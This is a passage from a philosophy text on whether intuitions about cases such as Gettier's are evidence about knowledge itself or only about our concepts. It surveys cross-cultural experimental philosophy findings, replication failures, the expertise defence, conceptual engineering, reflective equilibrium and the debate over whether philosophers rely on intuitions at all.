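A better test is whether a source could have failed by its own standards. Perception would have failed if cups had vanished whenever we reached for them, or if eye tests had given different results every morning. These things don't happen, which is some reason to trust our senses, even though we rely on our senses to know it. Intuition can also fail by its own standards, as the paradoxes about truth and sets show. We test it all the time in arithmetic, for example by adding a column of figures from the top and then from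 the bottom. But someone who finds zombies conceivable has no second way to work out whether they are possible. Circular support for intuition is therefore no worse in principle than circular support for perception, but outside logic and mathematics there is usually much less of it.

Defenders of perception also need something besides perception. The fact that cups stay where we see them supports our trust in our eyes only if such success is evidence of reliability, and nobody can *see* that it is. They may accept this because it seems true on reflection, or they may infer reliability from success blindly, as Boghossian thinks we use modus ponens. Either way, they can't dismiss every judgement that observation doesn't establish. They can still doubt the judgement that zombies are possible, because their defence of perception doesn't depend on it.

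## Agreement and variation in intuitions

One way to test an intuition is to ask whether other people share it. If readers in Kolkata and Rio de Janeiro also deny that Smith knows, this may look like confirmation, but if they say that he does know, somebody's intuitions may be unreliable. Since 2001, philosophers and psychologists in a field called experimental philosophy have surveyed people in different places about such cases.

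### What each view predicts

BonJour and Bealer expect agreement only under certain conditions. For BonJour, people who attend carefully to the same properties should usually see the same connections. Bealer thinks that people who fully understand a question and think well enough will reach mostly correct answers. Neither needs to predict that students reading a short story in a classroom will agree, since some will be tired or misread it.

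Supporters of different versions of the framework view expect different patterns of agreement in intuitions. If communities choose their schemes, as C. I. Lewis thought, communities with separate histories might well have different intuitions. Jackson expects speakers of a language to mostly agree, because they share a folk theory. Goldman's view allows any two people to differ, though people who learned the word "know" in similar ways will probably have similar concepts. Kornblith expects training to change people's intuitions by changing their background beliefs.

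All of these philosophers can explain why people agree about simple cases. They can also explain why someone's verdict might depend on how tired she is, since a person can misapply a concept or fail to notice a connection. Their views should differ most clearly when two people still disagree after understanding a question and thinking hard about it. Goldman can then say that both are right about their own concepts, while BonJour would say that at least one is mistaken. But Bealer allows that the two may have different concepts, so even here his prediction partly matches Goldman's.

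### The first surveys

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave American students a story like Gettier's. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. Thieves have recently stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The researchers asked the students whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

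*Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) reports that most students with a Western background denied that the man in a Gettier case has knowledge, but only 43% of those with an East Asian background and 39% of those with a South Asian background did. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich argued that such variation, if real, would undermine important projects in epistemology. However, each of the two Asian groups had only 23 students, all of whom answered in English.

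A second early study concerned names. In the story it used, John has heard only one thing about Gödel, that he proved a famous theorem. A man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript. Participants had to say which man John is talking about when he says "Gödel". Most philosophers give the *causal-historical* answer, that John is talking about the thief, because the name reached John through a chain of speakers that leads back to the thief. The *descriptivist* answer is that John is talking about whoever fits the description he associates with the name, in this case Schmidt. In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that Western participants were divided, while a strong majority of Asian participants gave the descriptivist answer.

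These results seemed to show that philosophers had mistaken the habits of their own culture for facts about knowledge and reference, but later studies got different results.

### What replaced them

In 2015 Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the car experiment with 140 participants and found no cultural difference. Hamid Seyedsayamdost also failed to replicate the original result. But these studies left open whether people who speak other languages share the intuition.

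Machery and colleagues tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife is late home from work. He phones a hospital, learns that it has admitted a woman with her name, and concludes that his wife is in hospital. That patient is someone else, but his wife is in another hospital because she had a heart attack as she was leaving work. So Paul has a justified true belief.

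The researchers first asked people whether Paul knew, yes or no. Later they asked them to choose between saying that he knew and saying that he felt like he knew but didn't actually know. They meant the second question to identify people who use "know" to mean only "feel sure".

Machery and colleagues recruited 521 people but analysed the answers of only 245, mainly because they left out anyone who misunderstood a story or thought a character's belief was unjustified. On the second question, between 64.9% and 94.6% denied knowledge, depending on the country and the story, and the countries did not differ significantly. On the plain question, most Bengali speakers said that the characters in the Gettier cases knew. Still, about a third denied it, whereas hardly any denied that a man looking at a red table in good light had knowledge. The researchers suspect that *jáná*, the usual Bengali translation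 of "know", can express either of two concepts, one of them closer to belief.

In 2017, a much larger study by Machery, Stich and colleagues, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, used the story about Paul at 24 sites in 23 countries, in 17 languages, and analysed answers from 2,230 people. When asked whether Paul knew or only thought he knew, most participants at 23 of the sites denied that he knew, usually between about 70% and 90% of them. These sites included one among the Nasa people of Colombia, who do not live in an industrial society. The exception was a group of Bedouins in Israel, but only 21 of them took part.

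Answers to the plain question were much less uniform. At about half the sites, they did not differ reliably from an even split. In France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and among the Bedouins, significantly more people said that Paul knew than that he didn't. Machery and colleagues found no geographical or linguistic pattern in this variation.

The wording of the longer answer, "he thought he knew, but he did not actually know", doesn't by itself explain why people chose it, because participants in the four-country study were much less likely to choose that kind of answer about the man looking at the table. The wording may still have helped some people notice a distinction they would otherwise have ignored. Other researchers asked 4,724 people in 19 regions about three stories, and found them 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases of justified true belief than in cases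 like Gettier's.

The estimated cultural difference in intuitions about names has shrunk but not disappeared. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) reanalysed data that Noah van Dongen and colleagues had collected from many studies. Across all the stories, 56% of Western answers and 45% of Asian answers were causal-historical. Some stories produced a difference in the opposite direction from the Gödel story. Disagreement within each culture is much larger than the difference between them.

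This variation within each culture is harder for philosophers to dismiss than the original finding. If the story has one right answer, nearly half the people in each culture get it wrong, even though the question is about how names work in ordinary speech. But the question may be unclear, since "talking about" could mean whom the name refers to when John uses it or whom John has in mind. Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot found that when people have to *use* such a name instead of answering a question about it, they use it as the causal-historical theory predicts. That is some evidence that many of the people who gave descriptivist answers misunderstood the question.

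### Order, wording and surroundings

Researchers have also asked whether the same person would answer differently in different circumstances, and have tested this with Keith Lehrer's story of Mr. Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly put a device in Truetemp's head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea why he has these thoughts and never checks a thermometer. Readers must judge whether he knows that it is 104 degrees when he correctly thinks it is.

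In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that people's judgments about whether Truetemp knows the temperature depended on what they had just read. People were less inclined to say he knows after reading a clear case of knowledge, and more inclined after a clear case of ignorance. This was worrying because Truetemp's situation is the same in either order. But the effects were statistically weak. Adrian Ziółkowski found no order effect in three replications, and he and his colleagues again found none with 1,626 participants. People still disagree about Truetemp, but apparently the order of the cases doesn't explain why.

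Later research has also failed to confirm many other reported effects. For example, some psychologists reported that people judge actions more harshly when a bad smell or a bitter drink disgusts them. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 studies of disgust, with 5,102 participants, and found only a small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The bitter-drink experiment found a large effect among 57 people, but Knobe reports that a replication with 1,137 people found essentially none.

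The order in which people consider cases affects some of their judgements about runaway trolleys. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a bridge may be less willing to approve of diverting the trolley. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on such moral cases, most of which they already knew. Stich and Tobia, in *Intuition and Its Critics*, report that order affected philosophers no less than other people, and in some cases affected only the philosophers. They also cite studies in which the typeface of a story, or a disinfectant sprayed on the questionnaire, affected philosophers' answers. Many similar experiments have failed to replicate, so those results deserve less confidence than the one about order.

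Stich and Tobia point out that such effects are a problem for mentalists too. The order of two stories doesn't change whether pushing the man is wrong, and it presumably doesn't change whether a person's concept of wrongness covers pushing him. So order effects are a reason to distrust the affected intuitions on both views, but they don't favor one over the other.

Changes to the story itself have larger and more reliable effects. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens. Most people who were asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible said no. But most people who read about Bill, a man there who kills his wife and children, said that he was fully responsible. The two answers can't both be true. Unlike an order effect, this inconsistency is between answers to different questions,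 and a philosopher can discover it by comparing her own reactions.

### Knobe against Stich and Machery

Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019) argued that intuitions vary far less between groups than philosophers had expected, citing 30 studies with 12,696 participants. Stich and Machery's *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021) accused Knobe of cherry-picking and listed 100 studies that had found differences.

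Counting studies is a poor way to settle how much intuitions vary. With enough participants, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. The studies on Stich and Machery's list had more than 40 million participants, but nearly all of them took part in a single moral experiment, and Stich and Machery say the total is misleading. Their list also includes Kim and Yuan's replication, with a pointer to one of its footnotes. But they have a good reply about the failed replications, which all concerned studies from two provocative papers. Researchers wanted to test those papers, while nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that Knobe cited as evidence of agreement.

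In a later paper, Knobe considers how large the differences are and whether groups are divided in the same way. In one study of people around the world, 47% said someone could have free will in a completely determined universe and 53% said no one could, and regions did not differ significantly. Toni Adleberg and colleagues examined fourteen cases in which other philosophers had suspected a difference between men and women, and found a difference in only one. Knobe admits that he expected many of these results to go the other way and can't explain them.

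Knobe notes in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that a study can find a significant difference and still reveal a striking similarity. Young children differ from adults, for example, but both groups show the same odd pattern when they judge whether someone acted intentionally. If Andy doesn't care how his frog will affect Janine, four-year-olds are more inclined to say that he upset her intentionally than that he made her happy intentionally. Adults judge similar cases in the same way.

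The two sides are partly answering different questions. Stich and Machery show many differences in intuitions, while Knobe shows that people in very different places often have similar patterns of intuition. The evidence they discuss favours Knobe on whether intuitions about Gettier cases vary across cultures, but it favours Stich and Machery on whether philosophers' intuitions differ from everyone else's.

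Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman asked 950 professors at 11 universities, including 75 philosophers, and 224 people without advanced degrees about a Gettier case. The philosophers' judgements differed dramatically from those of both the other professors and the lay people. Many philosophers have also found it intuitive that knowing a bank will be open on Saturday is harder when being wrong would have very serious consequences. David Rose and colleagues found that the stakes had almost no effect on such judgements among 3,530 people in 19 countries. Knobe counts this as agreement across cultures, but Stich and Machery point out that the people who agree with each other disagree with many philosophers.

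### Different stories and different concepts

Ernest Sosa has argued that when two groups give different answers in a survey, they may be judging different cases. Readers always add details to a story, and people from different backgrounds may add different ones. One reader of the car story might assume that Jill always buys American cars and that Bob knows this. Another might assume that Bob is relying only on the Buick. They could give opposite answers without contradicting each other, because Bob, as the first reader imagines him, has a good reason to expect any replacement to be American.

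Researchers can test this explanation by asking people what they assumed or by adding the missing details. If the disagreement disappears, it was not about knowledge. Otherwise, defenders of the intuitions need another reply.

One such reply is that the groups have different concepts. The Bengali results support it in one case, since people who seemed to disagree with Americans gave answers similar to theirs when a question separated knowing from feeling sure. A mentalist can accept this kind of explanation. Stich and Tobia note that variation between groups is no problem for someone who studies concepts, provided she says whose concepts she is studying.

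Bealer can also accept that if two communities use "know" for different properties, each may have true intuitions about its own property. But philosophers who study knowledge usually think it matters whether people have it. They would then need to explain why it matters whether Smith has the property *we* call "knowledge" rather than the one another community calls by that name. The intuition that he lacks ours doesn't explain this.

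The reply that people have different concepts is also less plausible when neighbours disagree. People in the same town are divided over free will, but they argue about it, change their minds and seem to understand each other. They could still have different concepts of freedom, but if every disagreement counted as evidence of different concepts, no survey could reveal a mistake.

### Whether survey answers express competence

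Ludwig has a more general objection to the surveys. He counts a judgement as an intuition only if it comes solely from conceptual competence, but many questionnaire answers come from haste, guesses about what the researcher wants, or attention to the wrong part of a story. Such answers would not be evidence about intuitions, however many people gave them.

Stich and Tobia reply that people are rarely aware of what influences their judgements. If the order of two stories affects a philosopher's judgement, she will still feel that she is just applying her concept. So by Ludwig's definition she can't tell whether she is having an intuition, and would have to run experiments to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, on his account, it is hard to know by introspection that one has an intuition. This reply is effective against anyone who uses the definition to dismiss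 experiments, but less damaging to Ludwig's basic point, because a careful person can reduce mistakes without being able to detect every one.

But Ludwig's objection applies to agreement as well as disagreement. If survey answers don't express competence, a philosopher can't dismiss the 2001 results and cite the 2017 results in her favour. She could answer that the later researchers checked whether people had understood the story and thought the belief justified. Those checks make the later study better, but understanding that Paul's wife is in hospital requires far less than what Bealer means by full possession of the concept of knowledge.

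Some results might suggest that better thinking brings people closer to philosophers' intuitions. Machery and colleagues gave participants a test with questions like how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The odds of denying that Paul knows were two to three times as high among people with the best scores as among those with the worst.

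This fits Bealer's view only loosely. People who do well on the test may read more carefully and notice that Paul was told about the wrong woman. Markus Kneer and colleagues tried to make people reflect, for example by delaying their answers or asking for reasons, and found no effect on their verdicts about a Gettier case and three other stories. So the people who reflect more may differ in some other way that explains their answers. Machery and colleagues also found that conscientious people were less likely to deny knowledge, and it is hard to see why conscientiousness would make anyone worse at understanding the concept.

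### The expertise defence

Another reply to the surveys is that they sampled the wrong people. Joachim Horvath compares philosophers with chess grandmasters and physicists, who would expect their judgements to vary less with irrelevant factors than a beginner's. On this view, students' answers about Smith don't matter if trained philosophers judge his case more reliably.

Philosophers might be less easily distracted by irrelevant factors, but the order effects in moral cases count against this. They might also have more accurate intuitions about knowledge itself, or be better at working out what their own concept covers. Either of these claims is harder to test, because a researcher would need to know the right answers. Michael Devitt designed experiments to show that experts have better intuitions about reference, but Stich and Tobia report that he admits the experiments failed.

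A chess grandmaster wins games, and a beginner who follows her advice will win more often. A philosopher who correctly denies that Smith knows has no comparable success to show for it. Other philosophers approve of her answer, but Starmans and Friedman suggest that this may produce an "echo chamber of intuitions". Students who don't share the usual reaction might also give up philosophy early, so that those who remain agree without having learned anything about knowledge.

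Still, philosophers do have some relevant skills. They are used to holding the details of a story fixed and separating what a character believes from what is true, which could well help them avoid some mistakes about Smith. These skills are a weaker reason to trust philosophers' judgment when they and other careful people understand a case in the same way and still disagree.

### Agreement that does not indicate truth

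Machery and colleagues suggest that people everywhere may share a "core folk epistemology", perhaps an innate one, on which knowledge requires more than justified true belief. They don't infer that everyone has the same concept of knowledge, since cultures could add different requirements. It also wouldn't follow that the shared requirements are correct. People could have inherited a mistaken way of judging who has knowledge, just as they have inherited a tendency to see the equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal.

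Edward Craig's account of why we have a concept of knowledge may explain this agreement. He argued that the concept meets our need to identify reliable sources of information. Everyone who depends on others has this need, so we should expect similar concepts in every society. Such a concept might well not count Paul as knowing, since someone who is right only because two patients share a name is not a good person to consult next time. We could then explain the agreement without assuming that anyone had discovered a fact about knowledge that was independent of our need for informants.

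Some shared patterns are also hard to accept as guides to the truth. Wesley Buckwalter described a mayor who signs a contract that he expects to help people. Someone has secretly swapped it for another contract, which happens to help them too. Participants tend to deny that the mayor knew he would help. But if he expects to harm people and the substituted contract happens to harm them, participants tend to say that he knew he would. Yuan and Kim found the same difference in China and South Korea. Unless knowledge is easier to have when the outcome is bad, people in several cultures share a mistake. A mentalist could instead say that their concept of knowledge is sensitive to harm, in which case they need not be mistaken.

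Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues asked some people whether there *are* laws that officials keep secret from those who must obey them, and others whether there *could be* such laws. In all seven countries where they asked questions of this kind, participants agreed more with claims about what actually happens than with claims about what is possible. Whatever is actual is possible, so this shared pattern of answers cannot be right as a whole unless people understood the two kinds of question differently. Perhaps they took the questions about possibility to be about what deserves to be called a law.

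Thomas Nagel has warned against treating consensus in a community as a substitute for correct reasoning, because consensus is only a statistical fact about what people think. Agreement can still be evidence, however. If many people work out a sum separately and get the same answer, they have probably added correctly, since mistakes would tend to produce different answers. Agreement about Gettier's Smith case would be equally good evidence if mistakes about knowledge varied as much. But if people share a concept or tacit theory that makes them all err in the same way, asking more of them adds very little evidence.

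### What surveys can and cannot distinguish

Suppose that everyone denied that Smith knows. BonJour could say that they all recognise something about knowledge, though he would still have to explain what that is. Goldman could say that they all have similar concepts. Even C. I. Lewis could accept the result, because people with similar needs may choose similar conceptual schemes, but he would have less evidence that they had a real choice.

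Now suppose that half of them said that Smith does know, and still said so after a long discussion. If the two groups also classified everyday cases differently, this would support the view that they had different concepts. Goldman and Bealer could both accept that the groups had different concepts and that each person's concepts produced their intuitions. They would still disagree about whether those intuitions can justify beliefs about anything outside the mind.

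Surveys are better at testing more specific claims. Jackson's idea that speakers share a folk theory will be less plausible for names if further studies also find that each community is almost evenly split. Researchers could test Kornblith's claim about training by questioning students before they study philosophy and again several years later. If the students changed their minds about Smith, while similar students in other subjects did not, their training would probably be the cause. But the result would not show whether the training had given them a better understanding of knowledge or a new habit of classification.

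Deciding between those possibilities requires knowing whether the students' new verdict was true. In the bat-and-ball problem, a calculation shows that the ball doesn't cost 10 cents, however many people say it does, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, which is too much. No such calculation can check a verdict about Smith.

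## What each view implies for philosophical method

A philosopher who wants to find out what knowledge is can build a theory on verdicts like hers about Smith if they are evidence about knowledge itself. If they are evidence only about her concept of knowledge, she has to settle for describing that concept or look for other evidence.

### A theory built on intuitions

Someone who accepts the source view can study knowledge from an armchair. Bealer describes the procedure in five steps:

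1. She collects intuitions, such as the intuition that Smith doesn't know.
2. She examines them critically, for example by asking whether a story left out something important.
3. She builds a theory that systematises the intuitions that survive.
4. She tests the theory against further intuitions.
5. She repeats the process until nothing needs to change.

Suppose she concludes at step 3 that knowledge is justified true belief that does not rest on a false belief. This excludes Smith's belief, which rested on the false belief that Jones would get the job. She then considers a driver in one of Bealer's examples, who passes what look like herds of sheep and believes there is a sheep in the pasture. The animals he sees are white poodles, but one real sheep happens to be hidden among them. Intuitively, the driver doesn't know there is a sheep there. If he formed his belief just by looking, without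 inferring it from another belief, her theory wrongly counts it as knowledge and she has to revise it.

Bealer defends two theses about this way of doing philosophy. The *autonomy* thesis is that philosophers can in principle answer, without relying substantively on the sciences, most of the central philosophical questions that can be answered by standard theoretical means. The *authority* thesis is that when scientists and philosophers both try to answer a central question, philosophers can in principle support their answer more strongly in most cases.

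Central questions, such as "What is knowledge?", ask what something must be, whatever creature or society is involved. Bealer thinks we can usually answer non-central questions, such as whether a plover knows that a fox is near, by combining a philosophical theory with empirical facts, much as engineers apply pure mathematics to a bridge. He also thinks philosophers can nearly always replace real examples with possible ones. A philosopher who cites patients with blindsight, for instance, could make her point by saying that there *could* be such patients.

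Bealer's argument for authority relies on modal reliabilism, the view that intuition has a necessary connection with truth in good enough cognitive conditions. In those conditions, a theory built on intuitions would have to be mostly true, but a scientific theory might not be, however intelligent the scientists were, because their samples might be unrepresentative in a way they could never detect. To defend autonomy, he adds that better thinkers have intuitions about more subjects, so their intuitions would bear on most central questions.

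Bealer's authority thesis compares what philosophy and science could achieve in principle, at their best, so it doesn't tell us whom to believe when an actual philosopher disagrees with an actual scientist. A philosopher in 1750 who had insisted on her intuitions about the shape of space, for example, would have been wrong. Someone who studies knowledge by consulting her intuitions could discover what knowledge is if she fully understands the concept and thinks well enough. Otherwise, her theory could fit all her intuitions and still be wrong, and she might never notice.

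### A description of a concept

A mentalist can collect the same intuitions and build the same theory, but she offers it as a description of a concept, which makes it easier to check. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, points out that if we want to describe what people mean, we have to weigh intuitions against other evidence, such as studies of how speakers use a word and psychological experiments on concepts.

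Such experiments might suggest that a concept has no definition. In 1975 the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis chose six everyday categories, such as fruit and weapons, with twenty members each. They gave people a minute and a half to list the attributes of a member. In four categories, only one of the listed attributes applied to all twenty members, and in the other two none did. Rosch and Mervis concluded that the members of such categories have only a family resemblance, like relatives who look alike without sharing any one feature. If the concept of knowledge is like this, philosophers who try to define it will keep failing.

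Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, replies that people may accept a definition that wouldn't occur to them in ninety seconds. He also borrows a test from William Ramsey. If "game" is a family-resemblance word, it should be easy to find games that don't meet any given definition, as Ludwig Wittgenstein did. Nearly all the counterexamples to theories of knowledge involve people like Smith, who meet the proposed conditions but lack knowledge. This is some evidence that "know" is not a family-resemblance word, although philosophers since Gettier have mainly looked for cases like Smith's.

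A mentalist can go wrong by treating a bias as part of the concept. For example, people attribute knowledge more readily when an outcome is harmful, and psychologists could investigate whether they do so because of their concept of knowledge or because they misapply it. If the concept is responsible, that answers the mentalist's question, but it doesn't establish whether harm really makes knowledge easier to have.

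### Research that takes over from intuition

On Kornblith's view, intuitions only pick out the first samples of knowledge, and research on people and animals that know things could then show what the samples have in common. When the research conflicts with an intuition, he is prepared to give up the intuition. According to Bealer's authority thesis, the intuition would usually have the stronger support, at least in principle. Their disagreement depends largely on whether "know" is like "water", a word for something whose nature has to be discovered by empirical research.

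The danger is that the research may end up being about something other than knowledge. Stephen Stich argues that only a conservative would care whether her ways of forming beliefs meet the standards that happen to be built into her language. Weatherson answers that we can't ignore what "know" means and still claim to investigate knowledge. If someone says that Smith really knows, but uses "knows" in a private sense, we have no more reason to be interested than if she called Smith a grapefruit in a private sense of "grapefruit". This is a good reply to Stich, and Kornblith can accept it because he thinks that the samples determine what the word refers to. But he then needs to show that his theory fits enough of the samples to be about knowledge.

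### Improving the concept

If people choose their concepts, a philosopher can try to give them a better one. Carnap called this *explication*, which means replacing an imprecise concept with a more exact one. According to Justus, he judged the replacement by four criteria:

- *Similarity:* people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- *Exactness:* the rules for using it are more precise.
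- *Fruitfulness:* it helps us to formulate general statements, such as scientific laws.
- *Simplicity:* it is as simple as the other criteria allow.

Carnap's example was the concept of a fish, which people once used for any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists found that cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have much more in common with each other than water animals do, so they adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. They could have chosen a concept closer to the old one, but the narrower concept lets them say much more about everything it covers.

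One concept can have several good replacements. Ecologists used to speak loosely of the balance of nature. Some now call a community of species stable if it stays close to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Others measure stability by dividing the community's average total biomass by how much that total fluctuates. Justus explains that the equilibrium definition connects stability with a well-developed mathematical theory but is very hard to test in the field. Biomass is easier to measure, but the biomass definition leaves out how the community responds to disturbance.

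Philosophers could likewise replace the concept of knowledge with several others. Biologists explaining what plovers do may find the concept of reliably produced true belief most useful. A court deciding whether a company knew its product was dangerous may need a concept that takes account of the company's evidence. The verdict about Smith can't refute either proposal, because it shows at most that the new concept differs from the old one in an unusual case.

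P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Suppose a woman worries that she doesn't know she has hands, because she might be dreaming. A philosopher who redefines "knowledge" so that she does know has not dealt with her worry.

Justus replies that Carnap wanted philosophers to clarify the old concept before replacing it, and that this clarification may be enough to resolve some confusions. He adds that Strawson needs intuition to reveal more than how people currently use their concepts, and that nobody has explained how it could. Strawson's objection still holds against anyone who offers a new concept as the answer to an old question, but it is weaker against someone who says openly that she has a different aim, as the ecologists could.

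Philosophers now call the wider project of assessing and improving concepts *conceptual engineering*. It covers political and everyday concepts as well as scientific ones. Sękowski (2022), in *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases*, asks how Gettier's argument looks if we distinguish revising a concept from applying it. Cases are useful for revision too. Someone designing a concept for picking out good informants may notice that Smith was right only by luck, and decide that the concept should exclude him. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) recommends thought experiments to researchers who study how people use computers. It likewise treats them as a way to find out what a conception implies rather than as a test of whether our initial intuitions are true.

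A conceptual engineer can choose a concept that doesn't serve her purpose, and she can often discover this by trying it out. She can also choose a bad purpose. To recognise that mistake, she has to judge what is worth wanting, and we can ask whether this judgement, too, reveals anything beyond her own outlook.

### Reflective equilibrium

Whichever aim a philosopher has, her general principles will sometimes conflict with her judgements about cases. She can then revise whichever she is less willing to keep, and continue until they all fit together. Nelson Goodman described this method in the 1950s, and John Rawls named its result *reflective equilibrium* in 1971. Bealer's five steps are one version of the method. The result is always provisional. *Understanding* (2026), which applies Catherine Elgin's account of the method to engineering, explains that a new example can force someone to revise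 her commitments again.

A person can reach equilibrium and still be wrong. In 1980 Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people expect tails after a run of heads, and that some might, on reflection, accept a principle that supports this expectation. Their principle would then fit their judgements about particular coins, and both would be mistaken. Elgin replies to such worries that a false account is very hard to make coherent, because its author has to ignore so much that she would normally consider. This is true when what she would normally consider includes independent evidence. For example, anyone who keeps a record of coin tosses will find that tails is no more common after a run of heads.

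C. I. Lewis compared such mutual support to the testimony of witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose there are ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty. Each of two witnesses has a 30% chance of naming the culprit and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Brown, the probability that Brown is guilty is 30%. If the second independently names him too, it rises to about 62%, but if the second just copies the first, it stays at 30%. If both witnesses are only guessing, each has a 10% chance of naming the culprit, and their agreement leaves the probability of Brown's guilt at its original 10%.

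Reflective equilibrium uses intuitions about cases as evidence for a theory. If each intuition is some evidence about knowledge itself, a theory that fits many of them can be much better supported than any one of them. If intuitions are evidence only about the concept of knowledge, a theory that fits them all describes that concept very well. If they all express the same tacit theory, their agreement adds little to whatever support that theory already had, just as agreement among witnesses adds little if they copied each other.

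Bengson divides philosophical inquiry into gathering data and developing a theory that handles the data. Reflective equilibrium is mainly a method for developing theories, and it can't make up for worthless data. *Understanding* includes a similar condition for engineers: a test result or prototype counts as evidence only if it has the feature they use it to illustrate. In Gettier's case, that feature is Smith's lack of knowledge, and the two views disagree about whether our intuition shows that he lacks knowledge.

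### When a theory outweighs a verdict

Philosophers don't give verdicts about cases the same weight in every subject. Weatherson observes that few people think a case like the surgeon's immediately refutes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, yet most epistemologists think Gettier's cases immediately refute the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. He thinks the moral philosophers are usually closer to right.

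On his view, counterexamples count against a theory, but they count for less if the intuition is weak, if the case is very strange, or if we can explain why the intuition misleads us. We should also ask whether the theory has unacceptable general consequences, whether it is simple, and whether it picks out something of theoretical importance. His defence of the old theory of knowledge then runs roughly as follows:

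1. A word refers to whichever property or relation does best overall at fitting how people use the word and at being *natural*. In David Lewis's sense, natural properties mark real similarities between things. Being a mammal is much more natural than being either a carpet or a battle.
2. Justified true belief seems fairly natural, since it combines a few simple and important features.
3. Rival theories fit our verdicts better, but they tend to be complicated. Philosophers have looked for a better theory for decades without success, which suggests that no natural relation fits all our verdicts.
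4. So "knowledge" may refer to justified true belief. If it does, Smith knows and our intuition is mistaken.

Weatherson thinks this conclusion is possible, though perhaps not likely. His main point is that we can't rule it out just by reporting the intuition about Smith.

A critic may say that anyone who accepts this conclusion has given "know" a new meaning. Weatherson replies that natural properties are rare, so people can change how they use a word quite a lot before another natural property becomes the best candidate for its meaning. He says that people in ancient times who called whales fish said something false. Carnap described the same change as the replacement of one concept by another. If Weatherson is right, philosophers who return to the old theory would be correcting a mistake about Smith, whereas on Carnap's description they would be adopting a new concept because it is simpler.

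Peter Klein suggested a better objection to Weatherson. Some justified beliefs are true because of a connection between the evidence and the facts, while others, like Smith's, are true by coincidence. Perhaps justified true belief just lumps these two kinds together, in which case it isn't natural and the theory loses the advantage that was supposed to outweigh the intuition. Weatherson finds this argument compelling at first sight and recommends it as a model of how to use counterexamples, because it explains what is wrong with the theory as well as giving a case that conflicts with it.

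Weighing naturalness against counterexamples makes any single verdict count for less, but philosophers still need verdicts. By Weatherson's own standards, a theory that conflicted with nearly all our intuitions about knowledge would be false. He also gives no rule for how much naturalness makes up for how many counterexamples, so two careful people could weigh them differently. And the argument is of little use to a mentalist who only wants to describe a concept. If her concept excludes Smith, a simpler theory that includes him describes it less accurately, unless the concept itself requires knowledge to be a natural relation.

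### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Herman Cappelen, Max Deutsch and Timothy Williamson think much of this debate rests on the false assumption that philosophers use intuitions as a special source of evidence. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen looked through well-known philosophical texts for three signs of reliance on intuition: a distinctive kind of experience, judgements that justify others without needing justification, and judgements based solely on conceptual competence. He found no evidence of any of them. According to him and Deutsch, philosophers support their claims about cases with arguments.

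Gettier's paper seems to fit this description. He says it is clear that Smith doesn't know, and gives the reason that Smith counted the wrong man's coins. Gettier doesn't use the word "intuition" when he presents the case. Ichikawa (2012), in *Intuition in Contemporary Philosophy*, notes that Kripke doesn't use it for his verdict about the name "Gödel" either.

Ichikawa thinks such facts about wording prove little. A chemist uses her eyes to see the colour of a sample, but her article reports the colour, not her visual experience. Likewise, Gettier could report that Smith doesn't know without mentioning the intuition that justified him in saying so. The word "intuitively" is no better as a guide, because philosophers also use it of things they know from experience, as Williamson's example of the mountains suggests. Often it may just make a claim more cautious.

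The comparison with chemistry also helps with the worry that the debate turns philosophy into psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having an intuition from the intuition's content. Gettier's premise is about Smith, not about Gettier's own mind, but having the intuition may still be his justification for accepting that premise.

### The replies to Cappelen and Deutsch

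According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Bengson replies that many of the texts Cappelen and Deutsch discuss contain language that plausibly refers to intuitions. He and Michael Devitt add that an author can argue for a verdict and also rely on an intuition for it, just as someone can check by touch what she has already seen. This second point is a good answer to anyone who infers from the presence of an argument that intuition plays no part, but it doesn't show that intuition does play a part.

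Nevin Climenhaga argues that philosophers use intuitions as evidence, because this best explains how they behave. They tend to believe what they find intuitive. When an intuition conflicts with their theory, they try to explain why people have it even though it is false. They also become more confident that a theory is wrong when several different kinds of case count against it, as we would expect if they treated each case as evidence.

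Cappelen thinks that explaining intuitions away is a waste of time, and that philosophers do it only because they believe a false account of their own method. But this doesn't explain why they care about having varied counterexamples. Andow (2021) suggests another possibility by imagining a thinker who wants people to understand her ideas but has no interest in persuading them. She might still ask her listeners how they would describe familiar cases, to find common ground. This could explain why philosophers discuss so many cases. It is less clear why someone who wanted only to be understood would give up her theory when a case went against it.

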